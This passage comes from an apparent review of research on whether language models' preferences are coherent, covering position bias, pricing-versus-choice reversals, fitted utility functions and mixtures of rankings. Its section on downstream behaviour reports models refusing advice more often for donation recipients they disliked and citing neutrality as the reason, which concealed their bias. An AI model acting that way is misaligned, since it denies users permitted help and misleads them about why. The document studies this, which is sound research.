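Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o's utilities were highly correlated across seven languages, several phrasings, and prompts with typing errors. The two results are compatible because a correlation over hundreds of very different outcomes depends mostly on the large gaps in utility, such as the one between receiving a kayak and an asteroid hitting the Earth. The correlation can stay high even if many close comparisons change with the wording.

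### Ranking backwards and adding a third option

A model that ranks four answers from best to worst should give the same list in reverse when asked to rank them from worst to best. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the two lists matched completely for 28% to 45% of questions, well above the 4% expected from random rankings. But even GPT-4o changed its ranking for more than half of the questions. It kept the same favourite 85% of the time, so much of the instability was further down the list.

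Another requirement is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding or removing a third option should not change how two options compare. If A has a score s_A and B has a score s_B, the Bradley–Terry model extends to larger menus by making each option's probability proportional to e raised to its score. The odds of A against B are then

P(A) / P(B) = e^(s_A − s_B),

whatever else is on the menu.

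Zhao and colleagues removed one of the four answers and compared the rankings of the other three. The rankings were 65% to 81% similar when they removed a wrong answer, and 50% to 66% similar when they removed the right one. These scores are hard to interpret because two random rankings of three options would average around 70% on this kind of score.

Buchanan and Foster's test is cleaner. They added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the first two, so there was no good reason to choose it. They then scored how much the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other changed. A score of 1 means no change, and 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three. The twelve models' scores ranged from 0.12 (Gemma 4) to 0.92 (Llama 3.1 8B). For most of the models, this was the weakest result among the tests that compared different portfolios.

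A threefold change in the odds often doesn't change which option a model usually chooses. If a model chose A over B 95% of the time, its odds were 19 to 1, and dividing them by three leaves it choosing A 86% of the time. If it chose A only 60% of the time, the same change lowers that to 33%, so it now usually chooses B. Buchanan and Foster therefore conclude that the order of the models' preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not.

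A model may score low on this test partly because it is decisive. Buchanan and Foster estimate that a given difference in value moves Gemma 4's log-odds almost 40 times as much as Llama 3.1 8B's. A model whose answers barely respond to anything will score well because they also barely respond to a third option.

### Does always answering "A" mean indifference?

Critics of *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues) objected that in some pairs, an option's position affects the model's answer more than its content does. On this view, position bias may override a preference the model has, and the preferences researchers measure are correspondingly weak.

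Mazeika and colleagues replied that order effects are how models express indifference when a question forces them to choose. Someone who doesn't care which of two options they get might say "A" every time. If models do the same, averaging over both orders correctly gives 50%.

They give three pieces of evidence. First, order effects became rarer as models got larger and more decisive. Second, averaging over both orders made the fitted utility functions better at predicting held-out choices. Third, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but chose based on the options themselves when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000.

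The improved fit doesn't show whether the model is indifferent or has a weak preference that its habit of choosing by position overrides. A utility function has no term for position, so removing the effect of position should improve the fit in either case.

Averaging over the two option orders can hide a preference. In an invented example, a model chooses between a bicycle and an armchair. It answers "A" 99% of the time when the bicycle is option A, and 95% of the time when the armchair is. It therefore chooses the bicycle 99% of the time in one order and 5% in the other, and the average of 52% looks like indifference. A researcher who took ten samples in each order would get "A" all twenty times in more than half of such experiments, and would then record an exact tie.

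The underlying probabilities give a different picture. Suppose the log-odds of answering "A" are the sum of a habit b and a preference v for the bicycle, which counts against "A" when the armchair is option A:

- Bicycle first: b + v = ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.60
- Armchair first: b − v = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

Half the difference gives v = 0.83, and half the sum gives b = 3.77. Without the position bias, the model would choose the bicycle about 70% of the time. Buchanan and Foster correct for position this way, using log-odds instead of averaged choices.

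Their results give some support to both sides. When the portfolios were identical, models showed a strong habit of choosing by label or position. All twelve models ranked a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk above its rival every time. But this score comes from the corrected log-odds, so it would be perfect even if the habit had overridden the preference in one of the two orders.

In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no clearly right answer, asking each question 20 times in each option order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so averaging over the two orders gave each option exactly 50% and hid the bias. They call a dilemma "position-locked" if the most common letter is the same in both orders. An indifferent model answering at random would be position-locked about 34% of the time, or on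 about six of the 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 and Opus on 11, both more than chance would explain.

Many of these locks disappeared when Won and colleagues changed how they ran the models. With reasoning switched on, the share of locked dilemmas fell from 100% to 22% for DeepSeek and from 61% to 22% for Opus. DeepSeek's choices also became much more lopsided, which would be unexpected if it had no preference. For Opus, much of the change came before reasoning was switched on, when the researchers stopped using Anthropic's command-line tool and queried the model directly. Won and colleagues do not treat the answers given with reasoning as the models' true values, and reasoning may itself create a preference. Still, their results show that always choosing the same letter is not good evidence that a model is indifferent.

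A finer version of the $3,000 test could separate the two readings. $3,000 is very unlikely to be exactly what the car is worth to GPT-4o, so there is probably a range of sums over which it always answers "A". A researcher could raise the sum in small steps through this range, ask in both orders, and compute v at each step. If the habit is overriding a preference, v should climb steadily from favouring the car to favouring the money, even while the answer stays "A". If the model has no preference anywhere in the range, v should stay near zero until the range ends. This flat stretch would suggest a preferential gap rather than exact indifference.

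Another approach is to offer a neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whose life to save for every pair of the same 11 countries, using a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair. When they removed that option, a hierarchy of countries appeared. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer that two options were equal or that it depends, and between 48% and 100% of answers to questions about stated preferences were neutral.

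These results show that forced choices can make preferences look firmer than they are. But a neutral answer can also come from training. Developers train models to treat people equally, so GPT-4o may say that all lives count the same whatever its other choices suggest. Mazeika and colleagues similarly note that a model may deny valuing some lives more than others when asked outright. A better test of whether a model is indifferent would be whether it gives the neutral answer on the pairs where it otherwise picks the same letter in either order, and not on other pairs.

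### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

People's preferences can also depend on whether they choose between options or put a price on them. In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer gamble but asked a higher price to sell the riskier one.

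Language models do the same. In a 2026 experiment of 25,920 calls, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 chose between gambles and, in separate conversations, named a selling price for each. The experiment used 28 pairs of this kind, three wordings, and each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings, with ten samples per question.

Because the choices and the prices came from separate conversations, the measure of inconsistency combines their probabilities. If a model chooses the safer gamble with probability p, and prices it higher with probability q, the chance that a random choice and a random pair of prices disagree is

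p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.35, this is 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59, or 59%. Some of that could be noise, since a model that answered both questions at random would give conflicting answers 50% of the time. But p and q would be equal if the choices and the prices reflected the same preference with the same amount of noise. The difference between them, here 45 percentage points, is the least disagreement that any pairing of the answers could produce.

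In the main wording, inconsistency averaged 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. The minimum disagreement fell less, from 34.2% to 27.1%, so most of the inconsistency that remained at the highest settings was not random. At those settings, models chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher 25.4% of the time, and did the opposite 5.3% of the time. People's choices and prices lean the same way. Inconsistency was low in eight further pairs where one gamble was plainly better, so the models could compare gambles when probability and prize did not favor different ones.

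This pattern implies a preference cycle once money is one of the options. Suppose a model chooses an 80% chance of $10 over a 20% chance of $40, but prices the first gamble at $7 and the second at $9. If each price is the least the model would accept for that gamble, it prefers the second gamble to $8 in cash, and $8 to the first gamble. But it chose the first gamble over the second, so its preferences form a cycle.

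The prices that language models give can conflict even when no gambles are involved. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to judge what a person would pay for various items, and what payment would make that person indifferent to exchanging one item for another. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, the exchange should be worth $10. The models' answers departed from this rule so much that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them.

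The cycle between the two gambles and the cash exists only if the model would stick to its prices in a direct choice. It might price the riskier gamble at $9 because the question draws attention to the $40 prize, and then choose the $8 over the gamble. That would be a pricing mistake rather than a cycle. Offering the model a direct choice between the cash and each gamble would distinguish the two. When Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman did this with people in 1990, they found that most reversals came from overpricing the riskier gamble, and only a small share from real cycles.

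## Whether one utility function fits a model's choices

Two studies with overlapping sets of options reached opposite conclusions about whether one utility function can account for a model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility functions to choices among 500 very different outcomes and found that the fit was close and improved as models became more capable. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, created better and worse versions of some of the same outcomes and found that models often became less likely to choose an outcome when it improved.

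### Fitting one scale to 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 models with publicly released weights and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose which pairs to ask about in rounds:

1. They started with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often.
2. They fitted Thurstone's model to the answers, which gave each outcome an average utility μ and a standard deviation σ.
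3. Among the remaining pairs, they picked ones whose average utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons so far.
4. They asked about these pairs, fitted the model again, and repeated the process.

For N outcomes, Mazeika and colleagues ask about 2N log₂(N) pairs by default. With 500 outcomes, that is about 9,000 pairs, or 7% of all possible pairs. Almost any scale will predict that a model prefers a kayak to an asteroid strike, so close pairs are the most informative.

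They then used the fitted utilities to predict the model's majority choice in pairs they had held back from the fitting. For GPT-4o, the predictions were right 92.0% of the time. As a baseline, they ran the same procedure on a program that answered "A" or "B" at random, and the predictions were right 50.3% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues take from the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs the objection that one can fit a utility function to almost any set of choices. The baseline answers this objection because the utilities fitted to random choices predicted the held-back choices no better than chance.

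The fit was closer for more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues call this an effect of scale, but they measured scale by scores on the MMLU exam, which correlated with predictive accuracy at 0.76. They also estimated the probability that a model's answers about three randomly drawn outcomes would form a preference cycle. It fell steeply as MMLU scores rose, to below 1% for the largest models.

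Part of this trend may come from decisiveness, which also rises with capability and reduces cycles even when the ranking stays the same. In an average pair, GPT-4o chose the option it favoured 90.3% of the time. The random program did so 58.7% of the time, which is about the share that the more frequent side gets in 20 tosses of a fair coin. The majority of a decisive model's sampled answers is also less likely to differ from its underlying preference by chance, so a utility function will predict that majority better.

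Two other results go beyond decisiveness. A ranking says nothing about the distances between options, so Mazeika and colleagues tested the distances with lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If an agent maximises expected utility, the utility of a lottery L is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

U(L) = p₁U(o₁) + p₂U(o₂) + …

An even chance of outcomes with utilities 0.8 and −0.2 should therefore have a utility of 0.3. The error in this equation shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. It also shrank with rising MMLU scores, though less consistently, in cases where models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as each candidate's chance of winning an election.

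The other result comes from linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activity as it processed that outcome alone. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the probe's utilities predicted choices little better than chance. For one with 70 billion, they predicted choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. Large models therefore seem to represent something like a score for each outcome before any comparison. But a probe can pick up information that a model never uses, so this doesn't show that the score determines the choice.

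### Better and worse versions of the same outcome

Ajayi and colleagues start from the idea that improving an option should not make an agent less willing to choose it. Suppose a model prefers A to B, and A+ is A with more of whatever makes it good. If the model also prefers A+ to A but prefers B to A+, its preferences form a cycle.

To test this, *Incoherent Values?* turns outcomes from *Utility Engineering* into seven-step "ladders", with the original outcome at step 4, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. It leaves out outcomes that vary only in amount, such as sums of money, and ones that either happen or don't, such as the abolition of the US Electoral College. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new versions, and people revised some of them. In an accompanying example, the original is "A human is happy for ten minutes." The worst version describes a faint flicker of contentment,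 and the best describes happiness more intense than the person has ever felt.

Another model, GPT-5.5, checked the 146 ladders. The researchers kept the 100 ladders for which GPT-5.5 picked the better version in at least 95% of comparisons between steps, put all seven steps in the intended order, and found no strong evidence that most steps changed something other than the intended property.

The main experiment compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 outcomes from outside the ladder. Each comparison had 20 trials, ten in each order, which made 420,000 questions per model. For each ladder and each outside outcome, the result is a curve of seven choice probabilities, p₁ to p₇, so each model has 3,000 curves. A curve is strictly monotone, in the terms of the study, if it never falls:

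p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

A dip in the curve can reveal a cycle. When GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between steps of the happiness ladder and saving one alligator from death, it chose step 4 less often than step 3. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it chose step 3 over the alligator 70% of the time but step 4 only 40% of the time. By majority rule, it prefers step 3 to the alligator and the alligator to step 4. If it also prefers step 4 to step 3 when comparing them directly, its preferences form a cycle.

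When comparing steps on the same ladder, models picked the better version 97.3% of the time on average. But only 59.5% of their curves were strictly monotone, and this share ranged from 10.1% to 80.1% across 16 model configurations. The table also shows how many curves had a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Monotone curves, reasoning off | Monotone curves, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
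|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – | 81.5% | – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – | 83.6% | – |
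| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% | – | 84.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | – | 87.4% | – |

Larger models did not do better. GPT-5.4 Mini beat GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and Ministral 3B, with three billion parameters, scored about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this.

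Reasoning made a large difference only in the GPT-5.4 family, where it added 17 to 33 percentage points. Opus and Nemotron gained a few points, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid lost nine. But the GPT-5.4 runs with reasoning were limited to 150 or 200 tokens per answer, compared with 3,000 for the other reasoning models. The researchers discarded answers they could not parse, so if the limit cut off many answers, the remaining ones may not be typical.

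The scores also differed by topic. Without reasoning, an average of 68% of curves about life and species were monotone, compared with 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. With reasoning, the figures were 89%, 43% and 39%. Ajayi and colleagues think that models may reproduce disagreements about religion and freedom in their training text. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Life and species had four ladders and personal freedom had three, but religion had only one, so a single badly worded step could have lowered every model's religion score.

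### What a broken curve shows

Strict monotonicity is a poor measure of how often models have preference cycles, because a dip implies a cycle in majority choices only if the curve falls from above 50% to below it. If a model chooses step 3 over the alligator 90% of the time and step 4 over the alligator 80% of the time, it prefers both steps to the alligator, so there is no cycle, but the curve still fails strict monotonicity. Ajayi and colleagues do not report how many dips crossed 50%.

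Sampling noise can also break a curve, even if the model has perfectly ordered utilities. To see how much, we can build a model that has one utility function and still does well within ladders and badly on the curves. In Thurstone's model, the noise in two similar options may be correlated, since whatever makes happiness seem attractive at one moment will raise every step of the ladder. If the correlation is r, the formula becomes

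P(A, B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)).

Suppose each step adds 0.4 to an option's average utility, every σ is 1, and the correlation between steps of the same ladder is 0.98. For two neighbouring steps, the denominator is √0.04 = 0.2, and the model picks the better one Φ(2) = 98% of the time. The noise in the alligator option is independent of the noise in the ladder, so the denominator for comparing the alligator with any step is √2, and each step changes the choice probability much less. If the alligator's average utility equals that of step 4, the probability that the model picks the ladder option over the alligator rises gradually from 20% at step 1 to 80% at step 7.

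With 20 independent trials per step, this model's measured curve would be free of dips only about one time in five. The model would have near-perfect accuracy within ladders but a very low monotonicity score, although nothing is wrong with its preferences. Ajayi and colleagues describe a resampling check that could show whether noise explains the dips, but report no results from it.

However, the trials in the experiment were not independent. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so we learn little more from ten repeats of a prompt than from one. When the model answers without reasoning, most choice probabilities should be close to 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether it picks the ladder option in neither order of the options, one order or both.

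This reduces sampling noise, but each step is worded differently, and if a choice is close, a small difference in wording can tip the answer in all ten repeats. A fall from 1 to 0 would still be a cycle, but a fall from 1 to 0.5 means that the model started to choose by position. If that expresses a lack of preference, which is disputed, the fall violates transitivity without forming a cycle.

The dip at step 4 against the alligator may have come from the plainness of the original sentence, "A human is happy for ten minutes", which is much shorter than the versions Opus wrote around it. The check that each step changed only the intended property was lenient. Only nine of the 146 ladders passed it outright. For 115 the result was inconclusive, and the researchers kept these unless another check ruled them out.

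Noise and wording can make an orderly model fail the test, and the test will also pass a model whose choices don't change along the ladder. If a model always chooses the alligator, its curve is flat at zero, which counts as monotone. This isn't incoherent, since the model may value an alligator's life more than any amount of brief happiness, but the curve isn't evidence of coherence either. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest monotonicity score, 80.1%, but the lowest share of curves with a significant upward trend, 58.0%, so at least 22% of its curves must have passed without such a trend.

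Across the 16 configurations, monotonicity and upward trends correlated at about −0.54. Turning reasoning on reduced the share of upward trends in all six models tested with and without it, so some of the apparent gain from reasoning may come from flatter curves. The trend test also treats repeated answers as independent, so it reaches significance too easily.

Another test in the study better shows how much the ladder steps mattered. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts each choice from the ladder step and the outside outcome, then tested it on held-out pairs. They scored it by how often it gave a higher probability to a trial in which the model chose the ladder option than to one in which it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Shuffling the steps lowered the score from 0.961 to 0.757 for Opus with reasoning, and from 0.794 to 0.592 for GLM-4.5 Base. Knowing the step therefore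 added about 0.20 for both models, although they had the highest and lowest monotonicity scores.

For GLM-4.5 Base, the researchers measured the probabilities of the answers rather than asking the model to write them. This probably gave its curves fewer exact ties and so more chances to dip slightly. On average, a monotone curve accounted for 96% of the variation in its choice probabilities. The study's appendix says the trend ran in the wrong direction, which is hard to reconcile with a significant upward trend in 87.4% of curves.

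The gap between 97.3% and 59.5% arises partly because the two figures count different things. The first is a share of single choices, while the second is a share of whole curves, each of which fails after one dip. In 15 configurations, models compared all 21 pairs of steps on each ladder in both orders. They got all 42 answers right for 54% of ladders, while 63% of curves in the same configurations were monotone. When whole ladders are counted, then, models do no better within ladders than outside them, although getting 42 answers right is a stricter requirement than having seven probabilities in order.

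Some models still did better on the ladders than on the curves. GPT-5.4 without reasoning, for example, answered perfectly on 70 of the 100 ladders, but only 41.3% of its curves were monotone. This is good evidence that its choices against outside outcomes don't simply follow the ladder's order, but we can't tell from it how many of the failures were cycles.

### How both results can be true

The results are compatible because the studies asked questions of very different difficulty. Most pairs drawn from 500 varied outcomes are easy, and cycles are rare when at least one comparison in a triple is easy. Suppose a model ranks A above B above C, and makes a mistake 10% of the time on each neighbouring pair but never on A against C. Its answers form a cycle only if it gets both neighbouring pairs wrong, which happens 1% of the time. A ladder contains seven options that differ only slightly,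 and the score depends on getting every step right.

Converting the curve score to a per-step rate narrows the gap. If each of the six steps in a curve had the same independent chance q of not being a dip, then q⁶ = 0.595, so q is about 92%. The accuracy of GPT-4o's fitted utilities on held-out pairs is also 92%. The two percentages measure different things, but an 8% error rate per step is enough to make about four in ten curves fail.

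A low rate of cycles can still mean many cycles. Five hundred outcomes make about 20.7 million triples, so a 1% rate would mean about 207,000 cycles. A utility function that fits the choices closely may also miss more than noise. Chawla and colleagues found that in every model and dataset they tested, violations of strong stochastic transitivity were too large for any single ranking with random noise to explain.

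The disagreement about scale may have a similar explanation. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of widely varying ability, many of them now old, and the weakest models' choices were very disorderly. Zhou and Ackerman tested seven newer models. Fitted utilities predicted 93.6% of held-out choices for Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, and between 93.4% and 95.6% for the other six. Even small models may now be orderly enough that held-out accuracy no longer distinguishes them from large ones. The ladders, a harder test, don't show a benefit from size either.

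A single utility function is therefore a good summary of which of two very different outcomes a model will choose, and a poor guide to close comparisons. This matters for what one can do with the fitted numbers. Mazeika and colleagues used them to calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another. For N lives in country X, they fitted the curve

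U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X.

Two numbers of lives are equivalent if their utilities are equal. If two countries have the same slope a, one life in country Y is worth e^((b_Y − b_X)/a) lives in country X. With a slope of 0.2, a utility difference of only 0.46 gives an exchange rate of ten to one, on a scale where utilities run from about −3 to 3. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such estimates depend on small differences in the fitted utilities, and the ladder results call those differences into question.

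The context of a question could change these differences too. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed when the questions followed long records of software repairs. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models rank countries differently depending on the setting in which they are used. A utility function fitted in one setting may not apply in another.

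### Whether consistent preferences predict behaviour

A utility function that fits a model's questionnaire answers well could still predict poorly what the model does elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues began to test this by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a broader test in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied five leading models from two companies, which they did not name. They asked each model to choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, and separately to rank 36 of them. In all five models, the two methods gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. As with fitted utilities, there can still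 be many small disagreements despite correlations this high.

The models' preferences strongly predicted their advice. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to support, the ranking based on the model's answers correlated with its own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91. The prompts did not mention acting on preferences. But asking which recipient a model prefers is very close to asking which one a user should choose. The simulated user also called the decision subjective, which, as Slama and colleagues note, may have given the models permission to use their own preferences.

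Refusals also correlated with preferences. The researchers resubmitted each request for advice until they got a usable answer, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when the request involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of them also gave different reasons for refusing depending on the recipients' rank. When they refused to advise on their favourite recipients, they called the choice a personal decision for the user 96% to 99% of the time. For their least favourite recipients, they did so 51% to 61% of the time, and they more often said that they had to stay neutral. A user could not tell that the model's ranking influenced whether it helped.

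Preferences had little effect on how accurately the models answered questions. Slama and colleagues gave them yes-or-no questions about short passages and said the user would donate any winnings from correct answers to a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate, by less than one percentage point, when the money would go to recipients they preferred. One was less accurate, and the other two showed no clear relationship.

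The models then worked as agents with access to tools on 53 research tasks and 16 hacking challenges. They did no better for their five favourite recipients than for their five least favourite. The experiment was too small to rule out a slight effect.

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training models to be helpful may override their preferences whenever a user needs a task done well. If so, the preferences could still influence behaviour when it is less clear what would help the user. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations learned from text that are strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but not to affect effort. The researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the results may not apply to models that deliberate before acting.

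Zhou and Ackerman also found that a model's ranking of outcomes did not affect the quality of its writing, but in another test the stated consequences did. When the researchers said that success would fund something harmful, the models' pieces beat those written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time, and for grant abstracts only 29.9% of the time. But the researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained models against, so the drop in quality may reflect that training rather than the rankings found in forced choices.

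## Why models produce cycles

One utility function predicts most of a model's easy choices and misses many of the close ones. There are several possible explanations for the misses:

- Noise: the model has one ranking, and its answers vary at random around it.
- Shifting attributes: the model compares each pair on whatever attribute stands out, as Tversky's employer did with test scores and experience.
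- Several rankings: the model has more than one transitive ranking, and different answers draw on different ones.
- Partial knowledge: the model knows too little about some options to place them.

If a model always gives its most likely answer, cycles caused by noise should disappear, but cycles caused by shifting attributes should remain, because the model may be quite sure of each choice. Cycles caused by several rankings can also remain, since the most likely answer for each pair is then a majority vote of the rankings, and majority votes can form a cycle.

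If a model's answers come from a mixture of rankings, the probabilities of a cycle's three links (A over B, B over C and C over A) can add up to at most 2, by the triangle inequality. Shifting attributes can produce stronger cycles, with a total of up to 3. Partial knowledge could work through any of the other three causes, but the inconsistencies should mostly involve the options the model knows least about.

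### Testing for one noisy ranking

Chawla and colleagues make the fullest case for several rankings. They tested seven models with public weights on four tasks of 50 items each. Two tasks have right answers and ask which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two ask which of two jokes is funnier and which of two pedestrians a self-driving car should sacrifice. The pedestrians come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that put such dilemmas to the public, and they differ in age, sex, occupation and whether they are crossing legally. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders and in four wordings, labelled the options with random letters, and let reasoning models think before answering.

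They first tested whether noise around one ranking could explain the results. They ordered the items by how often each won, and measured how far each triple fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. For items i, j and k, from most to least often chosen, the shortfall is

max(P(i, j), P(j, k)) − P(i, k), or zero if this is negative.

If a model chooses i over j 70% of the time, j over k 80%, and i over k 65%, the shortfall is 15 percentage points (80 minus 65). The average shortfall expected by chance was estimated by simulating 1,000 sets of answers from a fitted curve. The curve turns the gap between two items' win rates into a choice probability, and it could have any shape as long as a bigger gap never lowered that probability.

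The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess remained when the researchers looked at each wording and order separately, though its size varied widely. It was typically 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

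The test that Chawla and colleagues used rules out only random utility models in which the noise is equally large for every option and independent between options. This doesn't support their broader conclusion that no random utility model can explain these choices. The test doesn't cover the utility functions that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which give each outcome its own noise level. It also doesn't cover correlated noise, which Chawla and colleagues list as a limitation.

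Correlated noise can produce large shortfalls. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 0.4, 0 and −0.4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in A and B has a correlation of 0.98 because they are alike, while the noise in C is independent. Thurstone's formula then gives 97.7% for A over B, 61.1% for B over C, and 71.4% for A over C. The last figure is 26.3 points below the first, even though all three come from a single set of average scores. Any random utility model is also a mixture of momentary rankings, so the important distinction is whether those rankings fall into a few distinct groups or scatter around one.

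The letters used as labels are another possible source of the excess. According to the published procedure, Chawla and colleagues drew two letters for each pair of items and used the same two for every wording, order and repeat. A model that favours one of the letters would lean the same way in every repeat of a question, and the test would count this as intransitivity. The researchers did not check for this bias.

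### A model with several rankings

To describe choices that one ranking cannot, Chawla and colleagues combine several Bradley–Terry models and add a chance of answering at random. Each answer comes from ranking k with probability π_k. With probability α_k the answer is then a coin toss, which allows for models that say they are picking at random. Otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the scores θ of ranking k. Altogether,

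P(i, j) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^−(θ_ik − θ_jk))].

Suppose a model has two rankings, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, and picks at random 10% of the time under either one. If i scores 2 points above j in the first ranking and 2 points below it in the second, the model chooses i 84% of the time under the first and 16% under the second. Overall, it chooses i 57% of the time (0.6 × 84% + 0.4 × 16%).

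The fitting procedure allows up to five rankings but favours using fewer. Because some of the rankings may have very little weight, the researchers report an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ_k π_k ln π_k). It is 1 if one ranking has all the weight, 2 if two share it equally, and about 1.4 if they split it 90 to 10.

| | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
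| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

*The fitting procedure did not converge properly.

On the moral dilemmas, the count ranges from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Gemma 4's single ranking puts saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals. People's answers in the Moral Machine split into three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, resembles Gemma 4's (correlation 0.68). Another, with 26%, puts doctors, executives and people who cross legally above children and pregnant women. The third, with 15%, is unrelated to Gemma 4's.

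The human data combine the answers of many people, so each person may have had only one ranking. Chawla and colleagues think a language model resembles such a crowd, because its training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values and its later training uses feedback from many annotators. They call this a "parliament of thoughts". But the number of rankings a model has varies by subject. Gemma 4 has one ranking of pedestrians and about three of jokes.

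### Confusion about Denver

Models also produce several rankings on questions of fact, where they suggest confusion rather than competing values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, put Denver third, nearly level with New York, while the model's main ranking puts it 41st. Triples that include Denver violate strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with an average of 5.7%. Qwen 2.5 14B shows similar confusion about Louisville.

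Partial knowledge predicts this pattern, since the inconsistencies cluster around particular cities. However, the pattern doesn't require several complete rankings. Denver's position would also vary under a single ranking if its score were much noisier than the others, and the test for a single ranking does not cover uneven noise.

A model with partial knowledge may give different answers because different questions bring out different pieces of that knowledge. Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, found that GPT-4o made the same factual mistakes whatever the phrasing or language of a question, but often gave conflicting answers when asked for the same information in a substantially different way. Similarly, comparing Denver with New York may bring out different facts about Denver than comparing it with a small city.

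Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with some knowledge of half-lives switch between several rankings, while models with none fall back on a single uninformative one. A model with knowledge of every half-life would also have a single ranking, so the number of rankings doesn't measure how much knowledge a model has.

### How good the evidence for several rankings is

The best evidence for the mixture is that it predicts choices it was not fitted to. Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs of items into five groups, fitted the mixture to four of them, and predicted the choices in the fifth. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without coin tosses. The gains were largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

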